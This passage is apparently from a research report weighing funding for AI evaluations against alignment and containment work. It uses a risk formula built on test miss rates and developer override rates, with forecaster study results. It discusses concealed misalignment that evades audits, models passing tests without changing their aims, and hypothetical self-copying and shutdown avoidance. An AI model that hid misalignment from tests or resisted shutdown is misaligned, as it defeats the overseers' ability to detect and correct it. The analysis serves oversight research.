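| Finding concealed misalignment | s from 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.68 points |
| Making tests harder to recognise | a from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.23 points |
| Testing before internal use | t from 0.95 to 1 | 0.22 points |
| Binding developers to results | k from 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.51 points |

Finding concealed misalignment has the largest gain in the table but the weakest evidence of success, because the saboteurs that auditors caught had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Kaur's analysis suggests looking for methods that better distinguish high-risk models from acceptable ones, instead of adding more prompts. In one of her illustrations, a red-team campaign finds the harm in 90% of high-risk models and wrongly reports it in 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign finds no harm, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts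 from a benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

Some of the gain may not require new science. In the earlier example where staff reported only 60% of a test's flags, raising that share to 90% would lower u from 0.52 to 0.28. This would lower the risk estimate by 1.9 points if the other inputs keep their values from the running example.

Testing before internal use reduces risk more when the tests are better at catching misaligned systems. Closing the last five percentage points of the gap in coverage would lower the risk by 0.22 points in the central case, by 0.4 points if tests never missed a misaligned system, and not at all if they missed every one.

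Faster tests matter most in a fast takeoff. In the earlier example, testing misses 65% of misaligned systems after one month and 42% after two. If takeoff is fast, a method that fitted two months of testing into one would lower the total risk from 13.5% to 10.6%.

The false-alarm rate isn't in the formula for the total, so reducing it has no direct effect on the total. At L = 10, cutting false alarms from 10% to zero leaves the chance of catastrophe at 5% but raises the value of the weaker test from 0.24 to 0.30, because the developer can deploy more aligned systems.

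Fewer false alarms could also reduce overrides. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate systems are misaligned, and the weaker test flags 25 of them along with 95 aligned systems. About four in five flags are then wrong, and managers might learn to ignore them. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, nearly three-quarters of the flags would be right. No audit described here measured whether managers respond to the false-alarm rate, so the effect on k is a guess.

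Rules that require developers to act on test results could backfire if the developers run the tests themselves. A company that must shelve any flagged system has an incentive to test less thoroughly. If a rule cut k from 0.2 to zero but weaker testing raised u from 0.5 to 0.65, the total would rise from 8% to 8.5%. The rule would do more harm than good if it pushed u above 0.6. Kaur recommends that developers register their decision criteria before testing, and that independent bodies assess the tests and keep some of the test material hidden. Registered criteria would make overrides easier to see, and independence would reduce the incentive to test badly.

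### Adding cost and the chance of success

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a change would help, but not how much it would cost to achieve or how likely the attempt is to fail. To compare projects, a funder can multiply the points each project would save by its chance of success, then divide by its cost. The costs, chances of success and sizes of improvement in the table are all invented.

| Project | Points saved if it works | Chance that it works | Cost | Expected points saved per $10 million |
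|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new way to find concealed misalignment (s from 0.4 to 0.2) | 1.4 | 20% | $40 million | 0.07 |
| Getting every developer to test before internal use | 0.22 | 60% | $10 million | 0.13 |
| A binding rule that cuts k by 0.1 | 0.5 | 30% | $10 million | 0.15 |
| Alignment research that cuts m by 0.1 | 1.5 | 10% | $50 million | 0.03 |

The project with the largest potential gain ranks last. If its chance of success were 50% instead of 10%, it would tie for first. Funders can rarely estimate such chances to within a factor of five, so a small lead in a calculation like this shouldn't decide a grant.

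The figures are also averages, and a funder cares about the effect of the next dollar. If several laboratories already pay for research on concealed misalignment, a new grant may only bring the same results sooner. A cheap study of miss rates might have a larger effect if nobody else plans to publish one and a regulator or developer would act on it.

### Do developers act on what they find?

The gain from all this work depends on the override rate, for which there is very little evidence. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is a clear case of a developer holding back a product because of a finding about its behaviour.

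One case is weak evidence of the rate. By the method used earlier for auditing games, a developer that has acted on one finding out of one could still have an override rate as high as 95%. The decision also concerned a public release, so OpenAI may have kept using the model internally, which would count as deployment in the running example. And it came after a summer of incidents that had put the company under unusual scrutiny.

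Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

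Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is evidence about k, because it makes the company's response to a future finding of misalignment depend on how close its rivals are. The decision isn't itself an override, since Anthropic had not found a misaligned system and deployed it anyway. An analyst might use a low k for a developer with a long lead and a higher one for developers in a close race. Such races may be most common in a fast takeoff, when undetected misalignment is also most dangerous.

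Developers can also deploy a system with extra precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests concerned misuse, but developers could respond to misalignment the same way. In the formula, this would be an override with a lower h. If precautions cut h from 0.25 to 0.10 for the systems that developers knowingly deploy, the estimate falls by 0.6 points, slightly more than if k were cut by 0.1.

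Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues say that most risk management is still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law. The running example's k of 0.2 is therefore still a judgement. Public cases will probably make 0.2 look too low, because a company has more reason to announce a cancelled release than a finding it ignored.

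### How much evaluation results would move forecasters

In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated how much people would change their minds about AI catastrophe if they learned the answers to particular questions. Both studies use the term "value of information" for the expected change in belief, not the gain from better decisions. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

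In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 debating and looking for questions that would settle their disagreement. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

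One of the best questions was whether the evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

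The median sceptic would raise the probability of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities. But that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so the expected change was small. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance and would change their estimates less.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find events that would change their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and small groups of superforecasters and concerned experts rated a selection. The table combines the evaluation-related questions from both studies, with median scores from Rosenberg and colleagues and mean scores from McCaslin and colleagues.

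| Question | Study | Sceptics or superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? | Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will the US require tests before deployment by 2030? | Rosenberg and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Will developers or experts conclude by 2030, after a costly incident, that a top laboratory's system behaved deceptively? | McCaslin and colleagues | 0.98% | 0.85% |
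| Will developers shut down an expensive system by 2050 because it sought power? | McCaslin and colleagues | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Will there still be no highly capable system by 2070 that also appears aligned? | McCaslin and colleagues | 0.37% | 14.71% |

A question can score only 1% or 2% on this scale and still have a large effect on the risk estimate. In the running example, suppose u is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Learning which is true would move the total from 8% to either 4.8% or 11.2%. The higher estimate is more than twice the lower, but the question would score only 2.6%.

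The zero for required testing is surprising, but it doesn't mean the participants thought tests were useless. They spent at most ten minutes on that question and gave no detailed reasons. They also seem to have considered everything such a law would imply about the world. A government might pass one because AI had become more alarming, which could offset any benefit from the tests. The concerned group already gave the law an 80% chance, so they would have learned little from its passage.

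The experts' 14.71% on the last question reflects more than detection. The question depends on how well systems do on alignment tests, whether anyone has built a capable aligned system, and what safety researchers think of it. The superforecasters became slightly less worried when they imagined a world without such a system, perhaps because that world might have no highly capable AI.

The samples are also very small. Only six experts answered that question, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average scores of any two questions. In the earlier study, participants answered the question about evaluators' findings twice, with slightly different wording. The sceptics' median score was 0.90% when they had an hour and 0.05% when they had ten minutes.

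Neither study included a direct question about u. A future study could ask whether, by a certain date, auditors will have missed more than half of the well-hidden flaws planted in a leading model. Forecasters could estimate the probability of catastrophe given each answer, and regulators could say whether either answer would change what they allow.

### Spending on alignment or containment instead

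A funder could skip evaluations and pay for work that makes systems aligned or limits the harm they can do. The running example somewhat supports this choice. Cutting m by 0.1 lowers the risk estimate by 1.5 points and cutting h by 0.1 lowers it by 2.4, compared with 0.8 for u. If each input instead falls by a tenth of its value, the reductions are 0.6 points each for m and h and 0.4 for u, which still somewhat favours alignment and containment. In the health economist's survey, containment was also the step that best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones.

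Another advantage of alignment research is that it doesn't rely on anyone being willing to act on bad news, because an aligned system has no misalignment to find. Containment, such as restricting what a system can access, can limit the damage from a misaligned system that every test missed. It may also help with systems that become misaligned after deployment, which the formula counts under other routes.

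The main reply is that alignment researchers need tests to learn whether their methods work. Kaur calculates that a benchmark of 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting a drop in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models they were comparing. With fewer prompts, they could abandon a method that halved the harm rate or keep one that did nothing. The problem is worse for hidden misalignment, because a method might teach a system to pass tests without changing its aims.

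In the formula, alignment and detection are partly substitutes. Halving m lowers estimated risk by three points and halving u lowers it by two, but halving both lowers it by four instead of five, because better tests have less to catch when fewer systems are misaligned. This is a reason not to fund both equally by default. But the formula omits the fact that good tests also help alignment research, which could easily outweigh the one-point shortfall.

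*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists failures of alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention separately. It notes that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that claims about overall risk also require checking other pathways and weaknesses that several safeguards share. For example, a containment system that depends on the same AI monitor as the pre-release audit could fail whenever the audit does. Money spent on containment is worth more if the containment would still work after the tests had failed.

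The case for containment is therefore strongest for a funder who expects u to stay high whatever researchers do. A funder who thinks tests could improve quickly, and that developers would act on them, has more reason to pay for evaluations. On present evidence, a sensible compromise is to first fund measurements that would also guide alignment and containment work, then use the results to decide whether to make larger grants for new tests.

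### The danger of false reassurance

Better-funded evaluations could also make people too confident. A developer might take a clean result as proof of safety, deploy a system it would have held back, and watch it less closely afterwards. In the two-choice model, the weaker test leads to such a deployment at L = 12, raising the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%. Deploying is still rational in that case, but a developer that mistook a miss rate of 0.5 for 0.1 would also deploy at L = 50, where the expected loss is much greater than the benefit.

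Developers could cancel the gains from a better test by becoming less vigilant. Suppose research cuts u from 0.5 to 0.4, but developers then monitor passing systems less carefully, so h for undetected misalignment rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The total returns to 8%, and any larger rise in h would leave the world less safe than before the research.

A benchmark can easily miss harmful output that is rare. Kaur calculates that if a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, a benchmark of 520 independent prompts will detect none 59% of the time. At one in 10,000, the figure rises to 95%. Whenever the benchmark detects none, a press release could accurately say that testers observed no harmful responses, even though the model sometimes produces them.

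The remedy is to publish what a result rules out. For a harm as rare as one in 10,000, Kaur would let a laboratory that tested 520 prompts and saw no harm claim only an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm's rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about advanced models, she found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. She compares this with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they demanded larger and better-designed trials rather than abandoning them.

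Whether a weak test is better than none depends on what developers would do without it. If they would hold their systems back, a weak test gives them an excuse to deploy. If they would deploy anyway, even a test that misses half of misaligned systems can prevent some harm, as long as they act on what it flags and don't become less careful when it finds nothing. Most risk management is voluntary, so many developers would probably deploy anyway. But where a regulator forbids deployment by default, systems would be held back without a test, so the regulator should ask for a measured miss rate before accepting a pass.
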